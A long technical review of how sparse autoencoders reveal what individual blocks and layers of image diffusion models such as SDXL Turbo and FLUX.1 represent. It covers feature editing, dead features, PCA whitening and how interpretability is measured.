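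Features in up.0.0 tend to represent parts of things. In the sloth picture, they include party decorations (3603), the top of a tent (5005), the buttons on a suit (775), an animal's lower jaw (153) and collars (1550). Editing them has the expected effect and leaves the surroundings mostly unchanged. With an empty prompt, however, they produce abstract images with no visible connection to these parts, apparently because they need a suitable context, such as a suit for the buttons.

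The mid.0 features are active in consistent places: the bottom right of faces (4755), the left side of faces, especially animal ones (4235), people in the background (1388), and the left edge of the main object (5102). Yet editing them barely changes the picture, and activating them on the empty prompt does almost nothing. Surkov and colleagues suspect that the block encodes position and the relations between objects. In their conference slides, they label one bottleneck feature "inside" and another "highest in a group", which fits that idea. But these labels describe where the features are active, which is weak evidence about what the block does.

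The researchers also looked at the first five and last five features in each dictionary, because one prompt and its most active features could easily make the blocks' roles look more distinct than they are. These ten features amount to a random sample, since training starts from random weights. The blocks mostly kept their roles in this sample, but with less sharp boundaries. For example, down.2.1 had features for anime and cartoon style, and up.0.1 had a feature that adds and removes dogs' eyes.

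### Texture and colour

To check these impressions on more features, Surkov and colleagues gave each feature a texture score, the CLIP similarity between the word "texture" and the image that the feature produces on the empty prompt. They also measured how much the colours vary where a feature is active. They took ten images from the top 5% of those that activate the feature, then computed the average colour of the active regions and the average distance of their pixels from that colour. Both averages give more weight to positions where the feature is more active. The distance is the sum of the differences in red, green and blue, so its maximum is 765.

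| Images | Texture score | Colour spread |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 features | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0 features | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0 features | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1 features | 0.20 | 73.8 |
| Random images | 0.13 | 90.7 |
| Real textures | 0.18 | not measured |

The up.0.1 features have the highest texture score, higher even than pictures of real textures. I would be cautious about relying on this score alone, because up.0.0 features score as high as the real textures even though their empty-prompt images have no visible connection to what activates them. CLIP may give a fairly high score to any picture that has a pattern and no recognisable object.

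The colour measurement is better evidence because it uses ordinary generated images. Each block's average covers about 1,280 features, which gives a margin of error of about one point, so the gap of at least 10.9 points between up.0.1 and the other blocks is too large to be sampling error. Region size is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Small regions tend to contain fewer colours, but up.0.0 features are also active in small regions and have a spread of 86.3.

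Features in up.0.1 tend to favour particular colours, but many don't. The standard deviation within the block is 20.6, larger than the gap between the blocks. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen up.0.1 feature has a narrower colour range than a randomly chosen down.2.1 feature about 69% of the time.

### How far an edit spreads

If up.0.0 and up.0.1 control local properties of the image, editing their features should mainly change the places where those features are active. Surkov and colleagues tested this at four edit strengths. They counted a patch as inside the active region if the feature's activation there was above the median for the image's patches, and as outside if it was zero. They then measured how much the pixels changed in each region, on the same scale as the colour distances.

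The table below gives each pair of numbers in the order inside the active region, then outside, rounded to whole numbers. The published table's caption gives the opposite order. By that order, up.0.1 features would change the picture three to five times as much where they are inactive as where they are active, but the paper's text reports that up.0.0 and up.0.1 have stronger effects inside the active region. The formula for the edit also supports putting inside first, because it adds nothing at positions where s is zero, so any change there has to come indirectly, through later layers.

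| Block | β = −10 | β = −5 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148 / 116 | 124 / 94 | 101 / 79 | 129 / 106 |
| mid.0 | 69 / 32 | 39 / 19 | 33 / 15 | 60 / 30 |
| up.0.0 | 105 / 38 | 78 / 24 | 64 / 23 | 89 / 37 |
| up.0.1 | 125 / 27 | 73 / 16 | 69 / 22 | 99 / 35 |

An up.0.1 feature changes the places where it is active 2.8 to 4.7 times as much as the places where it is inactive. The ratio is 2.4 to 3.3 for up.0.0, about 2 for mid.0 and only 1.2 to 1.3 for down.2.1. At three of the four strengths, a down.2.1 feature changes the places where it is inactive more than an up.0.1 feature changes the places where it is active.

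The ratios are safer to compare than the raw changes, because the same β may not affect every block equally strongly. β multiplies each feature's own activation, and the blocks' updates may differ in size. But at every strength, the ratios also rise in exactly the order in which the blocks run. An edit in down.2.1 still passes through the other three blocks, each with ten layers of self-attention that carry information between positions, while an edit in up.0.1 is followed by far less computation. Some of the difference in how far edits spread may therefore come from a block's place in the sequence, regardless of its role.

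### Which features the editing benchmark picked

The later version of the study includes RIEBench, an editing benchmark in which features from an image made with an altered prompt are inserted while the original image is being generated. For each of nine kinds of edit, Surkov and colleagues counted how many of the selected features came from each block. The most features came from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style. The most came from up.0.0 for the other five: changing, adding or deleting an object, changing its content (a calm face to a laughing one, for instance) and changing its pose.

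The result for up.0.1 fits its proposed role well, except perhaps for backgrounds. The result for up.0.0 suggests that "local detail" is too narrow a description of the block, since replacing a rabbit with a pig changes more than detail. The most surprising result is that the procedure rarely chose down.2.1. It chose up.0.0 most often even when turning a dog that is lying down into one that is jumping, which looks like a clear change of composition.

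down.2.1 may still be important, even though fewer of its features were selected than from up.0.0. The count doesn't measure the size of each feature's effect, and down.2.1 features had the largest effects in most of the locality tests, so a few of them might achieve as much as many from up.0.0. The count also depends on how the selection rule compares activations between blocks. And the benchmark used the k = 160 dictionaries, which may divide up the same update quite differently from the k = 10 dictionaries behind the sloth example.

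In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, Surkov and colleagues no longer use the word "composition". They label down.2.1 "Change style / add object", up.0.1 "Change color/texture" and up.0.0 "Change detail", and they give mid.0 no role. The new label for down.2.1 arguably fits its features better than the old one. GPT-4o captioned the first ten and last ten features in that block's dictionary, and most of the captions name objects, materials or kinds of scene, such as eyewear, brooches, sneakers, luxury kitchens, spectator seating and yarn. Only a few, such as "Groups of people in collective settings", have much to do with arrangement.

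The two labels seem to describe different observations. Removing the whole block changes size, orientation and framing, which is composition in the ordinary sense. Editing single features mostly changes what is in the picture, or what kind of picture it is. "Style" is similarly ambiguous. It could reasonably describe both a cartoon feature in down.2.1, which affects the kind of picture, and a tiger-stripe feature in up.0.1, which affects a surface.

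### Reading the layout is different from controlling it

Tinaz and colleagues found much less specialisation in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where they examined the bottleneck and the nearest transformer block on either side. They labelled each feature with the objects it tends to be active on, then used the features to predict where the object named by each noun in a prompt would appear in the finished image. They compared the predicted regions for 5,000 prompts with the output of an automatic segmentation program.

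Tinaz and colleagues could predict the layout from any of the three blocks, even at the first denoising step, where the bottleneck's features gave an IoU of about 0.26. The block on the enlarging side was generally the most accurate and the bottleneck the least, which they attribute to the bottleneck's coarser grid (8×8 positions against 16×16). They also found features in every block that are active roughly evenly across the image and seem to represent style, setting or mood.

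This is consistent with the SDXL Turbo findings because it concerns a different property. In the earlier example, one block places a dog and a later block makes its coat brown. The later block has to put the brown in the right place, so its update differs between the dog and the background. A feature for brown fur will therefore trace the dog's outline, and a researcher can read the dog's position from it. Editing that feature changes the coat but doesn't move the dog, because the residual stream and the skip connections still carry the position set by the earlier block to the rest of the network.

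A layout is readable in a block if it can be predicted from the block's activations. The block controls the layout if changing the block's update, while the network's other inputs stay fixed, changes where things appear in the image. Prediction requires only a correlation across images, so it can work in any block that receives and uses the information. A vector's grid position is readable from the input of all four SDXL Turbo blocks, but this doesn't mean that all four control it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the block that gives the most accurate predictions is on the upsampling side, where SDXL's style block is, so equating readability with control would make it the composition block.

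If editing a block's features has a weak effect, the block may have little influence, or the same information may reach the image by another route. Tinaz and colleagues edited features only at the bottleneck. They could move objects by intervening early in denoising, but the edits had to be strong. The researchers suspect that skip connections and the unprompted pass of classifier-free guidance let information bypass the edit. Skip connections could also carry information around an edit to mid.0 in SDXL Turbo.

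Their experiments don't show whether the other two blocks control the layout equally well. The comparison also covers only three blocks that are close together, so it isn't very surprising that they contain similar information. A later block could be more specialised.

### What other methods found

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, examined later blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They wanted to stop the model from producing particular objects and artistic styles, so they looked for the blocks that matter most for each. Like Surkov and colleagues, they removed one block at a time and inspected the images. They chose up.1.1 for objects and up.1.2 for styles. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a different U-Net from SDXL, so these blocks don't correspond to SDXL blocks with similar numbers. Both are on the enlarging side, though, and the object block comes just before the style block. The SDXL Turbo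 benchmark gave a similar result, with up.0.0 leading for changes to objects and up.0.1 for style.

Removing up.1.2 made the style almost completely disappear. The objects were still visible after removing up.1.1, though more degraded than after removing any other block. Style in this model therefore appears to depend heavily on up.1.2, while several blocks contribute to the objects.

Before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on SDXL, users already knew down.2.1 and up.0.1 as the "composition" and "style" blocks. Surkov and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 2024 video tutorial by Matteo Spinelli, and present their own work as the first thorough and fine-grained study of these blocks. They already knew the labels when they interpreted the images, which is another reason to give the measurements more weight than the visual impressions.

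*InstantStyle* (2024), which describes a way to copy the style of a reference picture, also looked for the layers most relevant to style. According to *One-Shot Learning for Pose-Guided Person Image Synthesis in the Wild* (2024), it found that up.0.1 captures style and down.2.1 captures spatial layout. The second paper's own experiments with pictures of people indicated that up.0.0 also contributes to style.

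Other researchers give one block a different prompt from the rest. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) does this in SDXL, giving most of the network the prompt "A woman taking a selfie in a plain background" and one block the same prompt with "man" instead of "woman", or "complex" instead of "plain". If the picture changes accordingly, that block has some control over the subject or the background. This disrupts the network less than removing a block, because every block still receives the kind of input it was trained on.

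The same paper cites a result from B-LoRA, a method that trains small sets of additional weights (LoRAs) on a single picture. In B-LoRA's experiments, one SDXL block was closely tied to content and another to style. *UnZipLoRA* (2024), which later tried the method, calls this division coarse-grained because the content weights failed to reproduce the subject without the original picture's style. It uses more blocks to separate content from style.

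*One-shot Embroidery Customization via Contrastive LoRA Modulation* (2025) compares SDXL's self-attention outputs for designs and their embroidered versions. The differences were largest in down.1.1, down.2.0, up.0.1 and up.0.2, so no single block captured the embroidery style. The usual style block isn't enough, possibly because embroidery depends on fine stitches and hardly at all on colour. The label "style block" probably works best for styles that consist largely of colour and surface texture.

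All these networks are U-Nets, so their shape might cause the division. *SplitFlux* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that. It applies the prompt-replacement test to FLUX, which has 57 blocks in a row and no bottleneck. Giving a second prompt to blocks 1–19 never transferred that prompt's content or style to the image. Giving it to blocks 20–29 transferred the content in 100% of cases and the style in none, while blocks 30–57 transferred the style in 95% and the content in none. The test shows that content enters FLUX at earlier blocks than style, but these ranges are too broad to identify a single style block.

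## What do sparse autoencoders find inside FLUX?

Two groups have trained SAEs on FLUX.1's image activations and described the results in some detail. They found features for recognisable things such as hats, faces and an anime style, and could add some of these to pictures. The evidence is much weaker than for SDXL Turbo because most of it is example images.

### The model and its layer 18

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in August 2024 without describing its design, so Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, worked it out from the published code. The residual stream has 3,072 numbers per token. Each image token covers 16×16 pixels, so a 256×256 picture has 256 image tokens.

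FLUX processes the prompt as tokens alongside the image tokens. The first 19 blocks, called double-stream, use separate weights for text and image tokens but let them attend to one another. The other 38, called single-stream, use the same weights for both. The text vectors therefore change from block to block, whereas every cross-attention layer in SDXL receives the same encoded prompt.

Researchers can download two versions of FLUX.1, Schnell and Dev. Black Forest Labs distilled both from FLUX.1 Pro, and all three share one architecture. Schnell generates an image in one to four denoising steps. Dev needs 20 or more, but it learned guidance during training, so it doesn't need a second pass without the prompt.

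Both groups concentrated on layer 18, which is the last double-stream block when counting from zero. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin and colleagues chose it because it lies halfway through the model's parameters. Surkov and colleagues chose it because its activations were larger than in other layers, and because tests that involved removing layers, copying activations between runs and simple steering all suggested it was influential.

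### Why nearly every feature died

Shabalin and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, mostly using 256×256-pixel images that FLUX.1 Schnell generated in one step. They kept the images small to save computation, since FLUX.1 and its main text encoder alone take 48 GB of memory. They trained each SAE on 30 million vectors, about the number in 117,000 such images.

Their first attempts explained over 60% of the variance, but more than 99% of the features were dead, with or without the auxiliary loss. Fewer than 1,000 features were alive, though these seemed interpretable. They traced the problem to the activations, where a few dozen directions out of 3,072 held most of the variance, which would be unusual in a language model. Xu and colleagues later found a similar combination of good reconstruction and inactive features in two smaller diffusion transformers.

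A two-dimensional example shows why this is a problem. Suppose the vectors have a standard deviation of 50 along one direction and 1 along the other. The variances are 2,500 and 1, so an SAE that ignores the second direction loses only 1/2,501 of the total variance, or 0.04%. Learning the second direction would therefore barely lower the training loss, even if that direction distinguishes a hat from a helmet.

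Shabalin and colleagues solved this with PCA whitening, which works as follows:

1. Take the activation vectors from the first few training batches and run a principal component analysis (PCA). This yields 3,072 perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently, in the sense of having no correlation. The directions form the rows of a matrix W.
2. Multiply each activation vector x by W, which rewrites it in terms of those directions.
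3. For each of the new coordinates, subtract its mean m and divide by its standard deviation σ, so that x̃ = (Wx − m) / σ.
4. Train the SAE on x̃.
5. To return to the original space, convert the SAE's output ỹ with y = Wᵀ(σỹ + m).

In the two-dimensional example, each direction now holds half of the variance, so ignoring the second one loses 50% of the variance instead of 0.04%. Step 3 of whitening also removes the large average vector and the unequal spread, the two causes of dead features that Simon and colleagues identified. In FLUX.1, whitening brought the share of dead features below 30%.

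The PCA may not be essential, since Shabalin and colleagues found that subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation in each original channel worked about as well. This makes sense because the high-variance directions mostly coincided with individual channels, which puzzled the team. They suggested that these channels might carry position, the model's encoding of noise, or information from CLIP, but did not test these ideas.

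The usual treatment in language models is much milder. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the GPT-4 study behind the TopK recipe, subtracted each vector's mean across channels and scaled the vector to length one. Like LayerNorm, this leaves outsized channels much larger than the rest.

Whitening may have its own drawback. It penalizes an error in a direction that barely varies as much as an error in one that varies a lot. Some of the low-variance directions may not visibly affect the image, and a whitened SAE could use part of its dictionary to represent them. By contrast, Turri and colleagues showed that the large channels matter a great deal to image quality.

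### A dictionary made of real activations

Shabalin and colleagues also tried inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which Patrick Leask and two co-authors had developed for language models. ITDA copies its directions from the data, whereas an SAE learns them gradually. Each entry in ITDA's dictionary is an activation vector that the generator produced at some position in some picture.

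The procedure starts with a small dictionary and approximates each training vector in turn as a combination of a few existing entries. If the error exceeds a threshold, it adds the vector itself to the dictionary. An algorithm called gradient pursuit, rather than a learned encoder, selects the entries step by step, each time looking for the best match to the part of the vector not yet approximated.

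For example, suppose a dictionary starts with only (1, 0). Each new vector is approximated by a multiple of one entry and added to the dictionary if the squared error exceeds 0.5. The best approximation of (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × (1, 0), which has an error of 0.64, so the vector is added. The next vector, (0.8, 0.6), is not added because 0.96 times the new entry approximates it with an error of only 0.08. A lower threshold gives a larger and more accurate dictionary.

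ITDA builds a dictionary in minutes, orders of magnitude less time than it takes to train an SAE. A researcher can also trace each entry back to the image position it came from. But encoding a vector with ITDA requires a search, whereas an SAE needs one matrix multiplication and a TopK. Shabalin and colleagues tried limiting how many vectors were added early on, adding only the unexplained remainder of a vector, and merging similar entries by clustering afterwards, but none of these changes gave noticeably better reconstructions for the same dictionary size.

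At layer 18, ITDA generally reconstructed the activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size. But accurate reconstructions may use entries that mean little to people, so Shabalin and colleagues also compared how well the entries could be described.

### Equal scores for different kinds of feature

They automated the labelling by using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and judge. The explainer received several of the images that activated a feature most, with the active regions painted blue, and wrote one description for all of them. The judge received a single painted image and the description, and returned a score from 0 to 1. They instructed the judge to be very critical and to mark down vague descriptions.

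The test compared an SAE with 64,000 features and k = 64 to ITDA and to single neurons from the network's feed-forward layers. SAE features and ITDA entries scored about equally well, and neurons generally scored lower. A few neurons, however, scored very high. They were active on connected areas with a fixed meaning, and Shabalin and colleagues thought they probably influenced the picture.

When the researchers looked through the features, they found that ITDA entries usually represented general attributes, such as a colour, a texture or a region of the picture. SAE features more often represented concrete objects, such as hats and faces, and covered more of the relevant area. The scores did not reflect this difference, because a feature for blue patches and a feature for hats can both earn a perfect score, even though only the hat feature is useful for putting a hat on a character.

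The team did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that an ITDA entry is a whole activation vector, which mixes everything the network represents at one position, including the hat, its colour, the lighting and the place in the frame. SAE training can adjust a direction over millions of examples until it matches something that recurs across pictures. It is also unclear how meaningful the equal scores are, because Shabalin and colleagues suspected that their pipeline might favour simple properties such as colour, which would help ITDA. They left this for later work.

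### Steering works only in a suitable picture

Shabalin and colleagues steered FLUX.1 by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream at layer 18, over a chosen region of the picture. The effect often matched the images that activated the feature most, but it depended heavily on the prompt. A feature for anime style changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but had no effect with prompts like "A person".

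They suggested that each picture has its own local set of usable features, and that a direction added halfway through has little effect unless the earlier layers have already prepared something related. *SplitFlux* suggests a complementary explanation. It found that giving the first 19 blocks a different prompt from the rest had no effect on what the finished image showed, so the later blocks can evidently override what the earlier ones took from the text. They could also override an anime direction added at layer 18, because the 38 blocks that follow still receive the tokens for "A person", which contain nothing about a drawing.

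The example images took seven denoising steps, and the researchers steered only the first five because steering all seven produced noticeable artefacts. This may be partly because the SAEs were trained on one-step images, in which the network's only input is pure noise, whereas in the last steps of a seven-step run the network processes a nearly finished picture.

Subtracting features was harder than adding them. It worked in some cases, but it removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts, probably because a simple prompt produces an image with little to remove. Shabalin and colleagues reported no success rate for either kind of steering, so the share of the 64,000 features that has a useful effect is unknown.

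### Surkov and colleagues' FLUX experiment

Surkov and colleagues trained their FLUX.1 dictionary much as they had trained their SDXL Turbo ones. They ran FLUX.1 Schnell for one step on each of one million prompts and recorded layer 18's update to the image tokens. Each picture had 64×64 image tokens, and they kept the updates for a random 10% of them, or 410 vectors per picture.

| | Shabalin and colleagues | Surkov and colleagues |
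|---|---|---|
| Input to the SAE | Residual stream, whitened | Update of layer 18 |
| Size of training pictures | 256×256 pixels | 1024×1024 pixels |
| Training vectors | 30 million | About 410 million |
| Features | 64,000 | 12,288 |
| k | 64 | 20 |
| Where they add a direction | Layer 18 | Every layer from 18 onward |
| Pictures they steer | Schnell, 7 steps | Schnell, 4 steps; Dev, 25 steps |

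The first column gives the feature count and k for the dictionary that Shabalin and colleagues labelled; they also trained others with different settings. The two groups' setups differ in almost every way, so the table can't show which choice matters most. Training on the update may have helped Surkov and colleagues avoid some dead features, as it may have in SDXL Turbo.

Their steering is much more forceful. They multiply a feature's direction by a chosen strength and add it to the output of layer 18 and every later layer. If this continues to the end of the network, the 39 additions can accumulate to 39 times the chosen strength, ignoring anything the layers do to counteract them.

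Surkov and colleagues say that this method gives high-quality results. This may be because later blocks tend to override a single addition. However, a successful edit shows only that the direction has a consistent meaning for at least some of the layers that receive it, which could be anywhere in the last two thirds of the network. It is therefore weak evidence about what layer 18 itself does.

The features also work in Dev, although the SAE was trained only on Schnell. Dev's 25 steps pass through many noise levels that Schnell's single step does not. A plausible explanation is that both models were trained to imitate FLUX.1 Pro and may well have kept many of the same internal directions. Surkov and colleagues show example pictures at several strengths for both models. They did not run their editing benchmark on FLUX.1, so there is no figure to compare with SDXL Turbo and no measure of how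 often a feature fails to transfer.

### Later dictionaries for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5

Work from 2026 has added little to what is known about FLUX's features. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, trained an SAE on FLUX.1 Dev as part of a method for removing concepts from a generator. They skipped one transformer block at a time and chose block 35, whose removal damaged objects in the image. They then used the SAE's features to guide changes to the generator's weights. Their measurements come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and for FLUX.1 they show only a few before-and-after images. These images suggest that the SAE had features for the target concepts, but don't show what its other features represent.

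*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) describes a dictionary for prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5, another large diffusion transformer. The method starts with a list of concepts, including blond hair, sitting on horseback, a coffee cup and a car. Each concept gets ten numbers, which can be nonzero only for prompts that mention it. A linear decoder is then trained to rebuild about 1,500 encoded prompts from these numbers. The method has no encoder in this form and can't discover concepts that aren't on the list. It also describes only the prompt, as do Kim and Ghadiyaram's text-encoder SAEs, which they also applied to FLUX.1 Dev.

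No dictionary seems to exist yet for the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 or for FLUX.2, the successor to FLUX.1. A dictionary for Stable Diffusion 3.5 would be a useful test of whether the FLUX.1 findings generalise, since both models process text and image tokens jointly.

### Is there a division of labour among the layers?

No one has used SAEs to show that FLUX.1's layers specialise as SDXL Turbo's blocks do. The best evidence for specialisation comes from the prompt-replacement test in *SplitFlux*, where blocks 20–29 transferred content and blocks 30–57 transferred style. However, the test measured style only by colour. Its prompts had the form "a photo of a {color} object", and a transfer counted as successful if the object took on the second prompt's colour. The result therefore resembles the finding that up.0.1 changes colours in SDXL Turbo, but it does not show where FLUX.1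 determines brushwork, lighting or an anime look.

The test was also fairly small, with ten prompt pairs and ten random seeds for content, and the same numbers for colour. The boundary at block 30 looks gradual in a second experiment, in which the researchers trained small sets of additional weights on a single picture. The weights from the content blocks alone often failed to preserve the subject's identity. Adding the weights from blocks 30, 31 and 32 one by one preserved more of it, but also brought in more of the picture's style.

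In Jiang and colleagues' study, removing block 35 damages objects even though it lies among the colour blocks. This result is compatible with the division because removing a block and replacing its prompt test different things. Replacing the prompt at a block leaves the rest of its input intact, including any object that earlier blocks have already formed. Removing the block takes away everything it does, and a block can be necessary for drawing an object well without deciding which object appears.

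FLUX.1's layers also differ in how much they depend on position. *FreeFlux* (2025) altered the position codes in the attention layers, one layer at a time, and measured how much the picture changed. Layer 2 depended most on position, while layer 0 depended least and relied instead on how similar the tokens' contents were. These extremes are only two layers apart, so the dependence evidently doesn't change smoothly through the network, and describing the layers as a simple sequence from layout to detail to style would miss it.

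SAEs could extend these tests by showing which objects, textures or colours each layer adds. Besides double-stream layer 18, Shabalin and colleagues trained dictionaries on an earlier double-stream layer and on single-stream layers 9 and 18, which fall within the content and colour ranges of *SplitFlux* respectively. They compared how well these dictionaries reconstruct the activations, but not what their features represent. Measuring the colour spread of the features and the reach of their edits, as Surkov and colleagues did for SDXL Turbo, would show whether the two single-stream layers differ in this way. New dictionaries trained on block updates would better isolate what each layer adds.

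## How interpretable are the features, and how is that measured?

In SDXL Turbo's down.2.1 dictionary, GPT-4o gave feature 9 the label "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". Someone who accepts that label may be claiming any of three things about the feature:

- Specificity: when the feature is active, the picture contains glasses.
- Sensitivity: when the picture contains glasses, the feature is active.
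- Causality: turning the feature on puts glasses in the picture.

A feature can have one of these properties without the others. A feature that is active only on round sunglasses is specific but misses most eyewear. One that produces the reflections on lenses may be active on nearly every pair of glasses, yet add only a glint, not glasses, when someone turns it on elsewhere. Surkov and colleagues therefore measured the three properties separately, as Hoagy Cunningham's team had done for language models.

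### Specificity

Surkov and colleagues measured specificity without labels. For each feature, they drew ten images from the top 5% of those that activate it, as in their colour measurement, and averaged the CLIP similarity of all pairs. Random images score 0.57 and images made from the same prompt score 0.89, so realistic scores fall between the two.

| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
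| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

In down.2.1, the features score about 60% of the way from random images to same-prompt images, and the neurons about 25%. Scores vary a lot within each group, with standard deviations of about 0.1. If they are roughly normally distributed, a random down.2.1 feature scores higher than a random neuron from the same block about 79% of the time. In mid.0, the figure is only 60%.

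Surkov and colleagues also tried PCA on down.2.1. The 50 directions along which the updates vary most averaged 0.66, about the same as neurons. The average fell to 0.64 for the first 100, 0.61 for the first 500 and 0.58 for all of them, almost the same as for random images. So replacing neurons with another set of directions isn't enough to explain the SAE's advantage.

One problem is that CLIP compares whole images, while a feature is often active in only a small part of one. If a feature were active on suit buttons, all ten images would show people in suits and would score well whether the feature represented buttons, lapels or formal occasions. The score can also be too low for a feature like the animal-print one in up.0.1, which is active in pictures that have little in common except the pattern.

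Neurons scored lower on the same test, which is somewhat reassuring, but SAE features might score higher simply because they follow the theme of a picture more closely than neurons do. A better test would compare only the parts of each image where the feature is active. For each feature in their diffusion transformers, Xu and colleagues already cut a patch from each of 64 images, centred on the position where the feature is most active. They use these patches to find features that match a written query, but the similarity among a feature's patches could also serve as a specificity score.

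The test also covers only strong activations. An average down.2.1 feature is active somewhere in about 6% of random images, so the top 5% of those make up roughly 0.3% of all images. The score shows that these few images resemble one another, but it doesn't cover the other 5.7%, where a feature for glasses might be weakly active on bicycle wheels.

The choice of CLIP to measure similarity seems to matter less. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar score for SAEs trained on CLIP's image encoder, but uses DINOv2 to measure similarity. The SAE features scored much higher on average than the original neurons, even when there were no more features than neurons, and larger dictionaries hardly raised the average further. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that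 needs no outside model, and reports that it largely agrees with scores that do.

### Labels written by GPT-4o

Measuring the other two properties requires a description of what the feature is supposed to represent. Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o write one for each down.2.1 feature. GPT-4o received 5 images in which the feature was inactive, 9 in which its average activation ranged from 10% to 90% of the maximum, and the 5 with the highest activation. (A shorter description in the same paper gives a total of 14 images instead of 19.) It also received copies of the images with an active feature, in which a white mask hid the inactive regions. GPT-4o then wrote up to 400 words of reasoning, followed by a label of at most 15 words.

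The table sets some of the labels beside two images from each feature's top 5%, described by their prompts.

| Feature | GPT-4o's label | Two images that activate it strongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Organizational/storage items for documents and office supplies | A file folder; two blue folders with dividers |
| 1 | Luxury kitchen interiors and designs | A kitchen with an island and bar stools; an unfinished bar with stools |
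| 4 | Rustic or Natural Wooden Textures or Surfaces | A whiskey bottle on a wooden table; roses and hearts on a wooden table |
| 5115 | Handling or manipulating various objects | A woman holding up a photo; a man holding up a tennis ball |
| 5116 | Athletic outerwear, particularly zippered sporty jackets | A football team's zip top; a half-zip sweatshirt |

Most of these labels fit, but not equally well. The "luxury kitchen" label for feature 1 doesn't fit the image of an unfinished bar, and the feature may have more to do with counters and stools. The label for feature 5115 is vaguer than its examples, which both show someone holding something up. The label for feature 5110, "Concept of containment or organized enclosure", would be hard to disprove with any picture.

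To check the labels, Surkov and colleagues computed the CLIP similarity between each label and the images that strongly activate its feature. The average was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images that SDXL Turbo made from the label. (Similarities between a text and an image are much lower than those between two images, so these numbers aren't comparable with the specificity scores.) The labels are clearly better than chance, but a label that was too broad, such as "clothing" for a feature that is active only on zipped jackets, would probably also get a decent score.

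Shabalin and colleagues suspected that their FLUX labels were biased towards colour, and these labels could have the same bias. In down.2.1, the regions that activate a feature vary in colour nearly as much as random images do, so colour is unlikely to explain much. They vary less in up.0.1, so a colour might often be the correct label there.

Surkov and colleagues found GPT-4o's captions for the features in up.0.1, mid.0 and up.0.0 unsatisfactory, which they attribute to these features' subtler effects. Sensitivity and causality scores therefore exist only for down.2.1, whose features are the easiest to name.

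### Sensitivity and causality

To measure sensitivity, Surkov and colleagues searched 1.5 million captions for the 100 closest in meaning to each feature's label. They generated an image from each of those 100 captions and counted the images in which the feature was active.

| Part of the image where the feature is active | Prompts close to the label | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 60% | 6% |
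| More than 10% | 40% | 0.3% |
| More than 30% | 27% | 0.1% |

The first row is the fairest measure for small objects, since even a perfect eyewear feature would rarely cover a third of the picture. The average of 60% is ten times the rate for random prompts, but it means that a feature is still absent from two in five matching images on average. The standard deviation across features is 32 percentage points, so some features are active in almost every matching image and others in very few.

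A low score can have causes other than the feature itself. Surkov and colleagues suggest that some labels are wrong or imprecise and that SDXL Turbo sometimes fails to draw what the prompt describes. A vague label such as "containment" also makes the search unreliable, because it is unclear which captions are closest to it. Another possible cause is that k = 10 allows only ten active features at each position. If several features represent glasses, different ones may be active at different times. Tinaz and colleagues saw this kind of overlap in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where several features were active on the same bowl of food. They suggest that one might represent food and another roundness.

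The causality test uses the empty-prompt images, in which a single feature replaces the block's whole update. The CLIP similarity between these images and the labels averages 0.19, nearly as high as the 0.21 for images that activate the feature naturally. GPT-4o wrote the labels without seeing the empty-prompt images, so it could not have fitted the labels to them. This is good evidence that down.2.1 features tend to produce the kind of content that activates them.

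The test is fairly lenient, though. The feature acts at every position, at ten times its usual strength, and no other content from the prompt interferes with it. A picture can match the label "sneakers" without showing that the feature could put sneakers on a particular person's feet. Surkov and colleagues also give no causality score for neurons or random directions, so it is unclear how much of the 0.19 is due to the SAE.

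Specificity and causality clearly come apart in mid.0, whose fairly specific features barely change the picture when edited.

### Labels from an object detector

Tinaz and colleagues had several objections to labels written by language models. Such models are poor at counting and at spatial relations, sometimes mention objects that aren't there, and give different answers when the prompt's wording changes. They are also expensive to run, which limits each label to a few dozen images. Tinaz and colleagues instead built what they call a concept dictionary, using only vision models and 40,000 generated images. It works as follows:

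1. One model (RAM) lists the things in a picture, another (Grounding DINO) finds them, and a third (SAM) traces their outlines.
2. The program rescales each feature's activation map to run from 0 to 1 and counts every position above 0.1 as active.
3. It computes the IoU between the feature's active region and each outlined object.
4. If the IoU is above 0.5, it adds the object's name to the feature's entry.

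Suppose a dog covers 40 positions and a feature is active at 30, of which 25 are on the dog. The two regions together cover 45 positions, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 25/45, or 0.56, and the feature gets the label "dog". A feature that is active only on the dog's collar, at 4 positions inside the outline, has an IoU of 4/40, or 0.1, and does not get the label. IoU is stricter than whole-image similarity because the feature has to cover the object and little else.

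Each entry is a list of words. One contains only "tree", another contains "white house" and "building", and a third includes "field", "pasture", "football field", "lawn" and "golf course". The third shows an advantage of lists, since the feature evidently represents stretches of grass, whatever their use. Tinaz and colleagues summarize each entry by averaging its words' vectors from Word2Vec, a model that gives words with related meanings similar vectors.

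They also measured how similar the words in each entry are. At the last denoising step, the average similarity between a word and the centre of its entry was 0.66, compared with 0.34 between the centres of different entries. This suggests that most entries have a theme. But single-word entries automatically get a perfect score, and the scores are based on words, not images. The published rule also gives no minimum number of images per label, so with 40,000 images, some words may have entered the dictionary through chance overlaps.

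### Features that no object describes

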